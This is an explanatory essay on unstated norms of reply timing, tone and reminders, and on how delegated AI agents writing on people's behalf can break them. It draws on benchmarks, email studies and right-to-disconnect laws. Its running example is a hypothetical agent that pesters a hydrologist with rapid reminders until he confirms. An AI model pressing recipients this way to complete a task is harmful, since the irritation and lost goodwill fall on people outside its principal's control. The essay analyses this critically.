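# Unstated norms of timing, tone and escalation, and how AI agents acting for people break them

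## What a tacit norm is, and why delegation exposes it

A tacit norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people enforce but seldom state. Most people at work know roughly how long to wait before reminding someone about an unanswered message, how formally to address a stranger, and when it would be inappropriate to write to that stranger's boss. Few could state these rules, and hardly anyone thinks to include them in an instruction. AI agents now write to colleagues, strangers, businesses and officials on a user's behalf, often with little information beyond the user's instructions.

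Suppose the organiser of a one-day meeting on river flooding tells her AI agent to get four invited speakers to confirm 14 May. Three answer within two days. The fourth, a hydrologist at a university abroad whom she met once, at a conference dinner, does not. The printer needs the programme in three weeks. The agent now has to decide several things her instruction didn't cover: whether to write again, how soon, in what tone, and whether at some point to try the hydrologist's department instead.

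The organiser is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The software that writes to the speakers is the delegated agent. Each speaker is a recipient, someone the agent contacts but who gave it no instructions. The principal chose the agent and can switch it off, whereas the hydrologist, as a recipient, just gets a message in his inbox.

### Norms, habits, rules and laws

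By the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think they should. Their wish to conform depends on those beliefs, so if the beliefs go, the behaviour should fade. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which Bicchieri co-wrote, puts the second belief more strongly, saying that people comply because they think others expect it and feel entitled to penalise anyone who deviates. "Others" here means the person's reference network, the people whose expectations count for them in the matter at hand.

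Suppose the organiser usually waits about a week before reminding a speaker, because other organisers do and because she thinks speakers would find a next-day reminder rude. She is following a norm because her waiting depends on what she believes about other people. If she learned that every organiser in her field sent reminders the next day and no speaker minded, she would probably start doing it too.

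A tacit norm depends on what other people do and expect, whereas a habit or a personal preference does not. The organiser answers email before breakfast, and would go on doing so if nobody else did. She likes one-line progress reports from the agent, whatever anyone else thinks of them. An explicit rule is one that somebody has put into words and passed on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an expenses agent instructed to flag anything over a hundred dollars and never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. The state enforces a law, whatever the parties think of one another. In the United States, for example, a marketing email must offer a way to opt out. An agent could respect the organiser's preferences, keep to its written rules and obey the law, and still break a tacit norm by writing to the hydrologist five times by Friday.

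These categories overlap. A department that publishes a promise to answer within five working days has turned a norm into a rule. Some people wait a week out of personal conviction and would do so whatever others did or thought. Rai and colleagues suggest a way to tell such convictions from social norms. Behavior driven mainly by guilt and shame may reflect a private standard, while behavior driven mainly by other people's anger and penalties is more likely to reflect a social norm.

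Bicchieri's two beliefs correspond to descriptive norms, which concern what people do, and injunctive norms, which concern what people think one should do. The two usually agree, so the difference is easy to miss, but they diverge on gossip. Gossip was a common answer when Rai and colleagues asked people how an onlooker would respond to someone's bad behaviour, but people rejected it when asked how an onlooker should respond.

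A mailbox of old correspondence records what organisers did. It may well show that they chased speakers late at night before a deadline, but it will rarely show that the speakers disliked it. An agent that copied the most common practice would therefore also copy the behaviour that people resent.

### Why the penalty is usually silence

A sanction is a response that penalises a breach, such as a rebuke. People who barely know each other rarely rebuke one another. Rai and colleagues collected judgements on 450 everyday breaches of norms from 871 online raters, with at least three raters for each scenario, and varied how close the onlooker was to the offender. Raters chose verbal or physical confrontation 35% of the time for family and close friends, 12.5% for coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends, and 8% for strangers. Across the same three groups, the share of responses that were to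 do nothing rose from 22% to 38% to 60%. Rai and colleagues explain this pattern by standing, the recognised entitlement of a particular person to complain or intervene. A stranger mostly lacks standing, and may commit a breach of his own by confronting someone anyway.

This evidence applies only indirectly to a hasty reminder. The scenarios tend to be more lurid (in one, a man wears his friend's and his brother's underwear). The raters were also judging an onlooker, whereas the hydrologist would be the injured party, and they were predicting behaviour rather than displaying it. Still, it would be odd if people confronted near-strangers more readily over smaller offences.

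The sender can't tell why the hydrologist hasn't replied. He may have shrugged off a clumsy message and forgotten to answer, complained about it to a colleague, or decided to avoid this organiser and her meeting. He may also be on a boat, measuring a river. Even if the sender knew that the silence was a sanction, she would not know what it was for. It could have been the hour, the use of his first name, or a reminder that came after two days. Silence therefore gives little information to an agent that is meant to learn from sanctions.

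### The personal agents of late 2026

How much of this falls to software depends on what the software is allowed to send. Three large AI companies launched personal agents in September and October 2026, starting with Meta's Muse in the United States. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can negotiate for its user and keeps working after the user closes the app, but it asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. The user also decides whether it may send mail or only read it. OpenAI followed with Dots, which Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, described as always-on agents that people can reach through Slack, Microsoft Teams and ChatGPT, and that ask for approval before sensitive actions. Users define what a dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).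 Subscribers to the ordinary Plus plan have had dots worldwide since 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an everyday use similar to the speaker booking but with more recipients, in which a dot spots a clash in the schedule of a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, is still a preview for American subscribers on a waitlist. In *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the company promises that Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and adds that an automatic classifier approves its actions. The product page, *Claude Duet*, is worded more loosely and says the agent waits for the user's ok "when it matters". A sample conversation on that page suggests what that could mean. Duet drafts an email to an investor and asks "Send from you?" before sending it. Earlier, it reports that it has asked a county office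 for an inspection date, but the conversation shows no request for approval of that message.

Claude can also send email through a user's Gmail account. It asks first by default, according to Anthropic's support page as quoted by TechRadar, although TechRadar's own headline described the feature as sending without permission. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members may turn off the asking, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. Anthropic's browser extension lets users approve a single action or always allow actions on a given site. So by default a person still approves most email before it is sent, but the makers allow that requirement to be loosened.

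Adoption has been quick. Fortune reported that, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, over 10 million people had used Muse. In the same magazine that week, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) presented the launch as part of a race for a place in people's daily routines.

### What delegation changes

When AI only drafted text, the user still chose when to send it and usually read it over. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) described a further step, in which an agent could in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply on its own. The instruction then has to cover the manner as well as the goal, but it doesn't. An organiser who writes "Get the four speakers to confirm 14 May" gives only the result, because another person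 would have understood the manner without being told.

A human assistant gets instructions just as short, but she has more context for interpreting them. She remembers that the hydrologist was charming at dinner and hopeless at email, or that a speaker took offence last year, and she belongs, at least at the edges, to the same reference network as the people she writes to. An agent with access to the organiser's mailbox has some of this history, but it lacks what happened only in person, such as the conversation at dinner.

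A language model has been trained on more correspondence than any human assistant has read, and it is probably better at the general conventions. It may be less reliable at judging how those conventions change with a particular relationship. Rai and colleagues put their scenarios to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. The models predicted penalties where the human raters expected people to do nothing, and their predictions matched the raters' less closely as the social distance between onlooker and offender grew. Newer models run the agents now (GPT-6 Astra in Dots, Claude Opus 5.5 in Duet), and they may do better. The weakness matters for delegation because the people a delegated agent writes to are often strangers or nearly so.

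The hydrologist never agreed to deal with an agent. The organiser can tell her agent not to send anything before nine, but he has no such setting. He may not know that a machine is writing to him, and sometimes he could not be sure which person it is writing for, because ChatGPT can send mail from, or on behalf of, a shared mailbox, according to OpenAI. He could write back and complain, but that takes effort and means confronting someone he hardly knows.

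Norms hold partly because people who break them face the consequences. An assistant who pesters a speaker gets a cool reception when they meet, and next time she waits longer. When a delegated agent breaks a norm, the consequences fall on other people. The messages distract and irritate the hydrologist, who then thinks less of the organiser because they carry her name. The agent loses nothing. The organiser could correct it if she knew what had gone wrong, but if she gets any sign of his displeasure, it is usually silence. Journalists have addressed their warnings about these products to users and given less attention to the people who receive the messages. TechRadar predicted serious embarrassment for some users, and Egbon (2026), in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox*, advised readers not to give Claude too much power, since letting it send emails without their approval could create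 problems.

Requiring the organiser's approval catches some breaches. Reading a draft, she would notice a first name where a title belonged. She is less likely to notice a bad rhythm of reminders, because the agent shows her one message at a time and each looks reasonable alone. Reviewing is also dull. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who has tried Muse, Dots and Duet side by side, calls it tedious in *Blame My AI Agent* (2026). He reports turning down every reply they draft, largely to keep control of what goes out under his own name. To avoid the tedium, a user can either write everything personally, as Siegler does, or stop reviewing.

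Siegler instead has agents read his messages and decide which need an answer, and he jokes that anyone who has not had a reply should blame the agents. The hydrologist may have a similar arrangement. If so, his silence is not a judgement on the organiser, and he is breaking the norm of answering invitations without knowing that he received one.

### A completed task and a broken norm

Suppose the agent writes to the hydrologist on Monday, again on Tuesday evening, and again on Wednesday under the subject line "Third request". He confirms on Thursday, so all four speakers have now accepted 14 May and the programme goes to the printer. The agent has done everything the instruction asked. But the calendar and email thread don't show that the hydrologist has decided not to speak for this organiser again, or that he has explained why to a colleague she hoped to invite next year.

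Sometimes this is mere carelessness, and a better agent would avoid it without hurting the task. But the third message may be what got the answer. Pressing harder can raise the chance of a confirmation this week, while the damage comes later and to somebody else. An agent can also be too patient. If it waits a fortnight before its first reminder, the organiser may be left with three speakers and a gap in the programme. Anyone who scores the two agents only by confirmed dates will pick the one that sent "Third request".

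## Choosing the moment to speak

A useful message can arrive at a bad moment. Friends planning a trip will be glad of hotel prices while they are choosing a hotel, but the same prices are a distraction when they are still arguing about which city to visit, and irritating once somebody has booked. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to separate timing from relevance. Hotel prices are relevant to the trip throughout, but they are well timed only while the group can use them and would not prefer to have them later.

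A user who asks a question chooses when the agent speaks, but an agent that keeps working after its user has closed the app has to choose for itself.

### Horvitz's threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for unrequested help that is still the natural place to start. At Microsoft, Horvitz worked on LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked a question, or did nothing.

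Let p be the probability that the user wants the help. There are four possible outcomes, since the program may act (A) or not (¬A) and the user may have the goal it is guessing at (G) or not (¬G). Horvitz gives each outcome a value u between 0 and 1. The expected values are:

- acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
- not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Setting these equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

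**p\* = C / (C + B)**

Here C = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), the loss from intruding on someone who didn't want help, and B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), the loss from leaving someone without help they wanted. The program should act when p is above p\*. If the two losses are equal, it should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want the help.

Suppose the organiser of the flooding meeting is planning it with two colleagues in a group chat that her agent can read. The agent has found out that the lecture room costs extra after six o'clock, but the three are discussing who should chair the afternoon. If they want to know about the room, telling them is worth 1 and staying silent is worth 0.4. If they don't, telling them is worth 0.6 and staying silent is worth 0.9. Then C is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, B is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the threshold is 0.3/0.9, or one third. If the agent thinks there is a one-half chance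 that they want to know, it should speak.

If the discussion about the chair has become delicate, an unwanted interruption might be worth 0. C is then 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.6, and the agent should keep quiet. Horvitz makes the same point about a user absorbed in another task. Hurry lowers the threshold, because missing help does more harm when time is short.

LookOut can ask before acting, so it does nothing when p is low, asks when p is in the middle, and acts when p is high. Asking first is useful when the action would disrupt the user more than the question would. It makes little sense in a chat, where asking "Would you like to know what the room costs?" interrupts about as much as giving the answer.

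Horvitz counts only the user's gains and losses. That was reasonable for LookOut, because nobody else saw its calendar windows. A delegated agent also interrupts people other than its principal. If it calculates C from the organiser's irritation alone, it will set the threshold too low for her colleagues, and especially for the hydrologist.

The rule also leaves out the value of waiting, because it compares speaking now with never speaking. With the first set of numbers and p at one half, speaking is worth 0.8 on average and silence 0.65, so the rule favours speaking. But suppose there is an 80% chance that the group will turn to the room within ten minutes, when the message will certainly be welcome, and a 20% chance that they will settle the matter without it. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, more than either speaking now or staying silent.

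Horvitz listed waiting for a less distracting moment among the paper's design principles. LookOut used a separate model to time its offers. People spent longer on long emails before opening the calendar, up to a plateau, so the program waited a few seconds before making its offer, depending on the email's length. Predicting when three people will get to the subject of the room is much harder.

### The PITCH benchmark

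In October 2026, Wang, Yu and colleagues published PITCH, a benchmark that tests whether language models can choose the right moment to speak. They had 89 people, in groups of two to four, hold 35 typed conversations of 15 to 25 minutes, 21 about research questions and 14 about planning a trip or event. The participants then reread their own chat and wrote factual messages that could have helped, with optional search tools and AI drafting. This produced 384 candidate messages.

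Every member of the group then judged where each message should have gone. They marked an ideal turn (a turn is one message in the chat) and an acceptable window, from when the message became relevant until it stopped being useful. In only 44 of the 1,091 judgments did they say the message should not appear at all.

The researchers removed phrases that would reveal where the messages belonged, such as "as you mentioned earlier", and gave the messages to 15 models in 28 configurations. In the live setup, a model saw the chat one turn at a time and decided at each turn whether to insert the message, with no chance to undo a yes. In an easier version, it could see five more turns before deciding, as an agent in a threaded chat could wait a little and then attach its message to an earlier turn. In the easiest version, it read the whole transcript and picked a spot.

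| | Matches someone's ideal turn | Falls in someone's window | Falls in everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the 296 messages for which the participants' windows overlapped.

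A model working live has to predict whether a better moment to speak is coming, without the full transcript that would show where the conversation reaches the subject. When it gets the timing wrong, it usually speaks too early. The models spoke before any participant's window had opened in 46.4% of cases, and after every window had closed in 1.0%. On average, they spoke about 27% of the way through a conversation, whereas participants placed the messages about halfway through. Giving the models five extra turns helped little, probably because their early placements were about 15 turns too early on average.

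Part of the drop comes from errors accumulating over turns. A model that wrongly waits can try again at the next turn, but speaking too early ends the attempt. Suppose a window opens after 25 turns, and the model has a 2.5% chance of wrongly speaking at each of them. It will speak too early 47% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁵ ≈ 0.47). Real agents are in much the same position, because they can always send a message later but can seldom take one back. An error rate that looks negligible for a single decision is therefore far too high for an agent that makes that decision all day.

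Lay people hired online to do the same task live were early too, in 39.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that models do worse than people, but their evidence is rather weak. They report the human sample as 192 placements in one passage and 331 in another. Even with 331 placements, the margin of error on the lay people's score of 23.7% is between four and five points either way, so chance could account for much of the gap with the models' 19.0%. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, scored 32.8%, well above the lay people. It is safer to conclude that the task is hard for anyone who can't see what comes next.

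The models' reasoning suggests that they mostly weren't trying to look ahead. An AI classifier sorted the reasons that 13 of the models gave when they decided to speak. In 92.8% of cases, the reason was that the message fitted the current point in the conversation. In 7.0%, it was that the moment was suitable, and in 0.14% the model explicitly weighed waiting. These figures leave out any cases where a model considered waiting and then waited. The models were also prompted only to decide whether to insert the message now, and were not told that an early message might do harm. Adding a sentence about waiting to the prompt might be an easy way to improve the results, but nobody has yet run that comparison on PITCH.

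The models may also have misjudged relevance, not just timing. Under the participants' instructions, a window opens when the message becomes relevant. Nearly half the live placements came before that point for every member of the group. The models may treat any overlap of topic as relevance, so that the word "room" is enough to trigger the message about the room.

### How far the participants disagreed

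The participants did not agree on the right moment either, choosing the same ideal turn for only 30% of the messages. Their choices were within two turns of each other for 54% of the messages, but at least 19 turns apart for the most disputed tenth. When participants discussed one another's placements and could revise their own, they kept 85% of the ideal turns they reviewed.

Participants agreed much more on which turns were acceptable. For 77% of the messages, at least one turn suited everyone who had placed the message. After the revisions, a participant's chosen turn fell within another member's window 76.1% of the time and matched that member's ideal turn 40.6% of the time. Models given the whole transcript of the finished conversation did about as well, at 76.8% and 37.1%.

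Some of the disagreement arose because a message could be useful at two points in the conversation. A suggestion about snacks fitted when someone first mentioned food, and again much later when the group came back to it. People tended to agree on the timing when somebody had asked a direct question, such as what the bus fare was. So an agent doesn't need to find the perfect turn, and it can fairly safely answer questions people have asked. With any other message, it should expect some of the group to prefer a different moment.

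PITCH is biased towards forgiving audiences. The participants came largely from American universities, wrote in English, and had no boss present. They judged the messages afterwards, when a researcher had asked them to think about each one, and were never actually interrupted. People may also be less forgiving of the fourth unrequested fact than of the first, but the benchmark tests only one message at a time.

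### A scheduler that counts messages

Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, divide an agent into a scheduler and a generator, a less crude design than asking a model at every turn whether to speak. The scheduler repeatedly decides whether to speak, and the generator writes a message only if the scheduler says yes. The scheduler also tracks the agent's share of the messages. In a conversation with n active participants, its prompt encourages the agent to talk more if it has sent less than 1/n of the messages, and to listen if it has sent more. After writing a message, the agent pauses for one second per word to imitate typing.

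Eckhaus and colleagues tested an AI agent in 21 games of Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority tries to survive the group's votes. Talking too much or too little looks suspicious. The agent ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It sent 4.28 messages per daytime round, compared with 4.54 for the human players, and the gaps between its messages were similar to theirs. The players knew that one of them was an AI, and 59.6% identified it correctly. Eckhaus and colleagues take this as a sign that people struggled, although guessing would have been right only about one time in seven. Message length, rather than timing, may have given the agent away, since its messages were more than twice as long as the humans'.

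The counting rule keeps an agent from dominating a chat, and it is easy to build and check. But it limits how much the agent talks and has little to do with when. An equal share is also the wrong target for most assistants. In the organiser's chat, with three people and one agent, it would allow the agent a quarter of the messages, which is a lot for an agent nobody had asked. The typing pause is also flawed because the agent doesn't reread the chat before posting, so it can answer a question that somebody else has just answered.

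### Putting a question to a busy person

Sometimes an agent asks a question because it needs the answer to continue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person with several agents. Suppose the organiser has one agent for the speakers, one for the catering and one for the room. The catering agent doesn't know whether lunch has to be vegetarian. The answer may be in last year's emails, or the organiser may be the only one who knows it.

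The model divides time into short periods. In each one, an agent can search old records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as collecting quotes, or send the organiser its question and carry on while the question waits. The organiser has a fixed probability of being free in each period, and answers one question at a time. Delay, searching, interrupting her and taking up her time to answer each carry a penalty, and the aim is to minimise the total.

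Wang, Liu and Wang show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one. In one of their examples, the organiser is free half the time, there is a 50% chance that the records hold the answer, and a search is a tenth as burdensome as an interruption. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but one with another piece of work should ask at once, because the answer can arrive while it does that work. The probability that the organiser ends up answering rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but asking at once still has the lowest total burden.

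Letting the agent withdraw questions helps. While the organiser is busy, the agent keeps searching the records and withdraws its question if it finds the answer. In the same example, this lowers the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, although the organiser again answers more questions. By this reckoning, the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how considerate it is. A withdrawn question has still made her phone buzz, and the model rightly counts that in the total.

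The best order for answering questions depends on everything in the queue. Suppose the speaker agent's question is urgent but the records will probably settle it, while the catering question is less urgent and the records probably won't help. If these are the only two questions, the organiser should answer the speaker agent first. If there is also a minor question about the room that only she can answer, she should start with the catering, because the speaker agent will probably find its answer in the meantime and she can then turn to the room. A priority score that rates each question separately cannot get both cases right. The paper's method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible and 18–31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask.

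These results assume that the system knows all the probabilities and costs, which is optimistic, and that a coordinator can see the whole queue. The organiser's own agents could share a coordinator, but the hydrologist's inbox has none, and each sender sees only one message, which seems reasonable on its own. The model also treats an interruption at three in the morning as no worse than one at three in the afternoon.

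### Outside working hours

People who get a work email in the evening tend to overestimate how quickly the sender expects a reply. Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, call this the email urgency bias and tested it in eight experiments with 4,004 people. In one, 739 public employees in Spain recalled non-urgent emails they had either received or sent outside working hours. Rating from 1 to 7 how much the sender expected an immediate answer, receivers averaged 3.64 and senders 2.63. In another, people imagined a non-urgent question from a colleague at the end of the day, and receivers averaged 4.01 and senders 3.19. Across all the studies, the gap was about half a standard deviation, which is sizeable for this kind of research.

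Senders and receivers were different people with different emails in mind, so nobody checked a receiver's guess against the actual sender. Senders may also have played down their impatience. When Giurge and Bohns added neutral observers, the observers' estimates fell between those of senders and receivers, which suggests that both sides err, receivers more so. The bias also occurs during the working day. One experiment found it just as strong then, while two later ones found that the hour made a difference.

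Delegated agents are likely to make this worse. An agent writes at twenty to midnight because it has just finished its previous task, whereas a colleague writing at that hour is awake and thinking about the matter. The hydrologist can't tell the difference, and may well take the hour as a sign that the organiser is anxious about her programme.

The simplest remedy is to hold the message until the recipient's morning. In a live chat the agent has to guess when a better moment will come, but here it can be fairly sure that nine o'clock tomorrow will do, if it knows the time zone. The other remedy is to say when a reply is needed. In the last experiment, a brief note saying this lowered receivers' estimates for non-urgent messages sent outside working hours. A note helps even if the agent is wrong about the recipient's hours. It has to be true, so if the printer needs the programme in three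 weeks, the agent should give that date and not write "no rush".

### The right to disconnect

One in five workers in the EU say they are contacted about work outside working hours several times a month, according to *Teleworking*, a page by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions. *Working anytime, anywhere* (Blanco Ameneiros, 2026), also from Eurofound, reports that frequent contact of this kind is among the features of working time that do most to raise stress and harm work–life balance. By 2025, 13 countries had turned the norm against such contact into law, with national provisions on a right to disconnect.

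The laws differ in whom they restrain. Since 2022, Portugal has barred companies with ten or more staff from contacting employees during their rest time (Baker McKenzie, 2025). French law lets employees ignore their devices after work and requires companies with 50 or more staff to draw up a charter with set hours for email. Australia lets the sender write but protects the person who doesn't answer (Clyde & Co, *Australia*, 2025). An Australian employee may refuse to "monitor, read or respond to" contact outside working hours unless the refusal is unreasonable (quoted in Wolters Kluwer, *Your right to disconnect is about to start*). Whether it is unreasonable depends on factors such as the reason for the contact, the employee's role and any pay for being available (Fortune, 2024).

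If a manager's agent messages staff in Lisbon at ten at night, the company would presumably be in breach of Portuguese law, even if no human knew about the message. In Sydney the company could send the same message, and the staff could usually leave it until morning. Most of these laws concern employers, so they generally don't cover an organiser who writes to a hydrologist at another university. Australia's law is an exception because it also covers work-related contact from people other than the employer, according to Ius Laboris' *Employee logging off from work*.

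Eight years after the rules came in, French employees are among the least likely in the EU to hear from work in their free time. Blanco Ameneiros counts this as evidence that such laws help, although a ranking can't rule out other causes. The European Parliament has called for measures to strengthen workers' right to switch off (Erne, *Burnout*, 2026). The European Commission is preparing a quality jobs act for the end of 2026, but it has consulted on options ranging from guidance to legislation, according to *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, EPRS.

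An agent can respect the norm without waiting for the EU to act, including in how it counts the time before sending a reminder. If it writes to the hydrologist at six on Friday evening and has no answer by eight on Monday morning, 62 hours have passed, but he may not have had a single working hour in which to reply.

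## Following up after silence, and when to stop

By Wednesday evening the hydrologist has had three working days to answer the invitation. His silence is now meaningful, but the agent can only guess at the reason for it. It has to rely on that guess to decide whether to remind him, how long to wait before reminding him again, and when to give up.

### What silence can mean

The invitation may have gone to his spam folder. He may have read it, meant to answer later, and forgotten. He may be busy, or still finding out whether he will be in the country on 14 May. Or he may not want to come, and be hoping that silence will spare them both an awkward exchange.

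When someone hasn't answered an invitation, a reminder helps if they forgot, but if they are undecided it helps more to give them time. If the invitation went to spam, a second email from the same address will probably go there too, so a phone call would work better. If they are politely declining by not answering, the agent should stop following up.

People often see an email and leave it for later. For *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior*, Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues (2019) interviewed 15 Microsoft employees and analysed the logs of 40,000 users. In one sample of logs, 26% of replies and forwards came some time after the first reading. The employees put emails off mainly because of the time or effort needed to deal with them. Some left emails with several recipients for somebody else to answer. One sometimes delayed replying so as not to seem "too available".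 Another sometimes chose not to reply, expecting the sender to write again or come to the office if the matter became more urgent.

A reminder gives that last employee useful information, which is a good reason to send one. An agent that never sent reminders would mistake a low place in someone's queue for a refusal. But reminders are useful in this way only while they take some effort. A second email from a colleague shows that the colleague still cares enough to write it, and the recipient can't infer that from a reminder an agent sends to everybody after two days.

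Senders tend to read silence harshly. In *Online Pauses and Silence*, Kalman and Rafaeli describe an earlier study of 13 teams spread across several countries, in which the most common problem was working out what a colleague's silence meant. They also ran an experiment in which 55 MBA students in Israel rated a fictional job candidate. After his interview, the candidate answered an emailed question within a day, after two weeks, or not at all for over a month. If he had interviewed well, his average rating was 5.27 out of 7 with the prompt answer, 3.81 with the late one and 3.44 with none. The delay made no significant difference if he had interviewed badly. With only about nine students in each group, the exact figures are uncertain. Kalman and Rafaeli also cite research in which people were more forgiving of delay when the other person had high status.

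An agent can make such misreadings worse by how it reports to its principal. For example, "He has not replied to three messages" sounds damning even if the agent sent all three since Monday.

### How long people take to reply

Chronemics is the study of how people use and interpret time when they communicate. *Pauses and Response Latencies* (Kalman, Ravid and colleagues, 2006) measured reply times in emails from Enron, an energy company whose messages US regulators published during an investigation; in a university's discussion forums; and on Google Answers, where researchers answered the public's questions for a fee.

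| | Replies | Average delay | Sent within the average delay | Sent within ten times the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 15,815 | 28.8 hours | 86% | 97% |
| University forums | 115,416 | 23.5 hours | 80% | 99% |
| Google Answers | 40,072 | 1.6 hours | 84% | 97% |

In each case, a few very late replies pull up the average, and most people answer well before it. The pattern also held for individuals. Of the 74 Enron employees with more than 50 replies on record, 70 sent at least 70% of them within their own average time. Kalman and colleagues propose counting a delay of more than ten times the average as silence, which for Enron is about 12 days.

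Private correspondence can be much faster. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied two million Yahoo Mail users. Half the replies came within 47 minutes and over 90% within a day, and the most common delay was two minutes. People replied more slowly to emails that arrived at night or at the weekend. On days when they received more email, they answered a smaller share of it, but no more slowly.

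This suggests that a reply usually comes soon or not at all, but the figures don't apply directly to the hydrologist. Kooti and colleagues looked only at pairs of people who had each sent the other at least five replies, whereas he has met the organiser once. Both studies also measured delays only for messages that got a reply, so the delays can't be used to work out how many people never answer.

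Because only 3–4% of replies take longer than ten times the average, Kalman and colleagues conclude with "better than 95%" confidence that no reply is coming after that point. They overlook that a sender who has waited that long has already ruled out the faster replies, so her chance of still getting one depends on how many people never reply. Suppose 95% of people eventually reply, and 3% of those take longer than 12 days. After 12 days, 2.85% of all recipients have yet to reply and 5% never will, so the chance that her reply is still coming is 2.85/7.85, or about 36%. If only half of people ever reply, the chance is about 3%.

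The share of people who never reply therefore matters as much as how quickly others reply, and it varies widely. *Causally Modeling the Linguistic and Social Factors that Predict Email Response* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labelled a sample of emails sent to public mailing lists in 2009. Emails whose sender seemed to expect a reply got one 53% of the time. A personal invitation should get a reply more often, because everyone on a mailing list can leave the answer to someone else.

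Researchers also disagree about which curve describes very long reply delays. Kalman and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve with a long tail of late replies. *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* rejects a power law for another set of emails, but warns that the data did not show which messages were replies. An agent would do better to count its principal's late replies than to rely on either finding.

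*When Can I Expect an Email Response?* (Tyler and Tang, 2003) reports that people judge when a reply is overdue from cues such as the other person's calendar, how much their working hours overlap, and how quickly the two usually write to each other. An agent with access to the mailbox can use some of these cues. If the hydrologist took nine days to answer the organiser's last email, three days of silence now mean very little.

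### A model of waiting and reminding

Let r be the share of people who would eventually reply without a reminder, and F(t) the share of those replies that arrive within t days. After t days, a share r(1 − F(t)) of all recipients are slow repliers who have yet to answer, and a share 1 − r will never answer unprompted. The chance that a silent recipient is about to reply anyway is therefore:

**r(1 − F(t)) / (1 − rF(t))**

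Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people would eventually reply without a reminder, and that 75%, 90% and 98% of those replies arrive within one, three and seven days. After one day of silence, the chance that a reply is still coming is 0.2/0.4, or 50%. It falls to 29% after three days and 7% after seven.

Now suppose that half of the people who will never reply unprompted have forgotten, and half are unwilling. If an agent sends 100 invitations and then reminds everyone who is still silent, the reminders go to these people:

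| Reminder sent after | People reminded | About to reply anyway | Forgot | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 days | 28 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 days | about 22 | about 2 | 10 | 10 |

The reminder is meant for the ten people who forgot, and they need it whichever day the agent sends it. Waiting until the third day instead of the first spares 12 people a needless reminder and delays the useful ones by two days. Waiting until the seventh day spares about six more people but delays the useful reminders by another four days. So the first few days of waiting help most, and waiting longer than a week spares hardly anyone else.

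The right day to follow up depends on how quickly people reply and how many ever do. If 90% of the replies came within a day, as in the Yahoo data, the chance of getting a reply without a reminder would fall to 29% after one day of silence. If only 53% of people ever replied, as on the mailing lists, that chance would be 22% after one day and 10% after three.

After a week, nearly everyone who is still silent has forgotten or is unwilling to answer. If the two groups start out the same size, and each reminder gets an answer from 60% of those who forgot and from none of the unwilling, the chance that a silent recipient is unwilling rises with each reminder, reaching 1/(1 + 0.4ⁿ) after n reminders.

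| Reminders already unanswered | Chance that the person is unwilling | Chance that another reminder gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 71% | 17% |
| 2 | 86% | 8% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% |

A third reminder would go to about six unwilling people for every one who forgot. Whether the agent should send it depends on how much an answer is worth compared with the burden of a reminder, a trade-off like the one in Horvitz's threshold. If an answer is worth ten times that burden, the agent should keep sending reminders while the chance of an answer is above 10%, which means sending two. It should send one if an answer is worth four times the burden, and three if it is worth twenty times.

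The model also suggests that the gaps between reminders should not shrink, because people need time to answer a reminder too. If replies to the first reminder follow the same curve as replies to the invitation, a quarter of the people it prompts will take more than a day to answer, and a second reminder the next morning would reach them before they reply. There is also less to gain from hurrying, because each reminder is less likely to work than the one before. The agent that wrote on Monday, on Tuesday evening and again on Wednesday should have spaced its messages further apart as it went, but it shortened the gaps.

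### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't account for a deadline. The printer needs the programme in three weeks, and the organiser might need eight days to find another speaker, so she has to stop waiting for the hydrologist on day 13, however likely he is to answer later. The agent could therefore remind him on days 4 and 9, and in the second reminder tell him when she will offer the slot to someone else.

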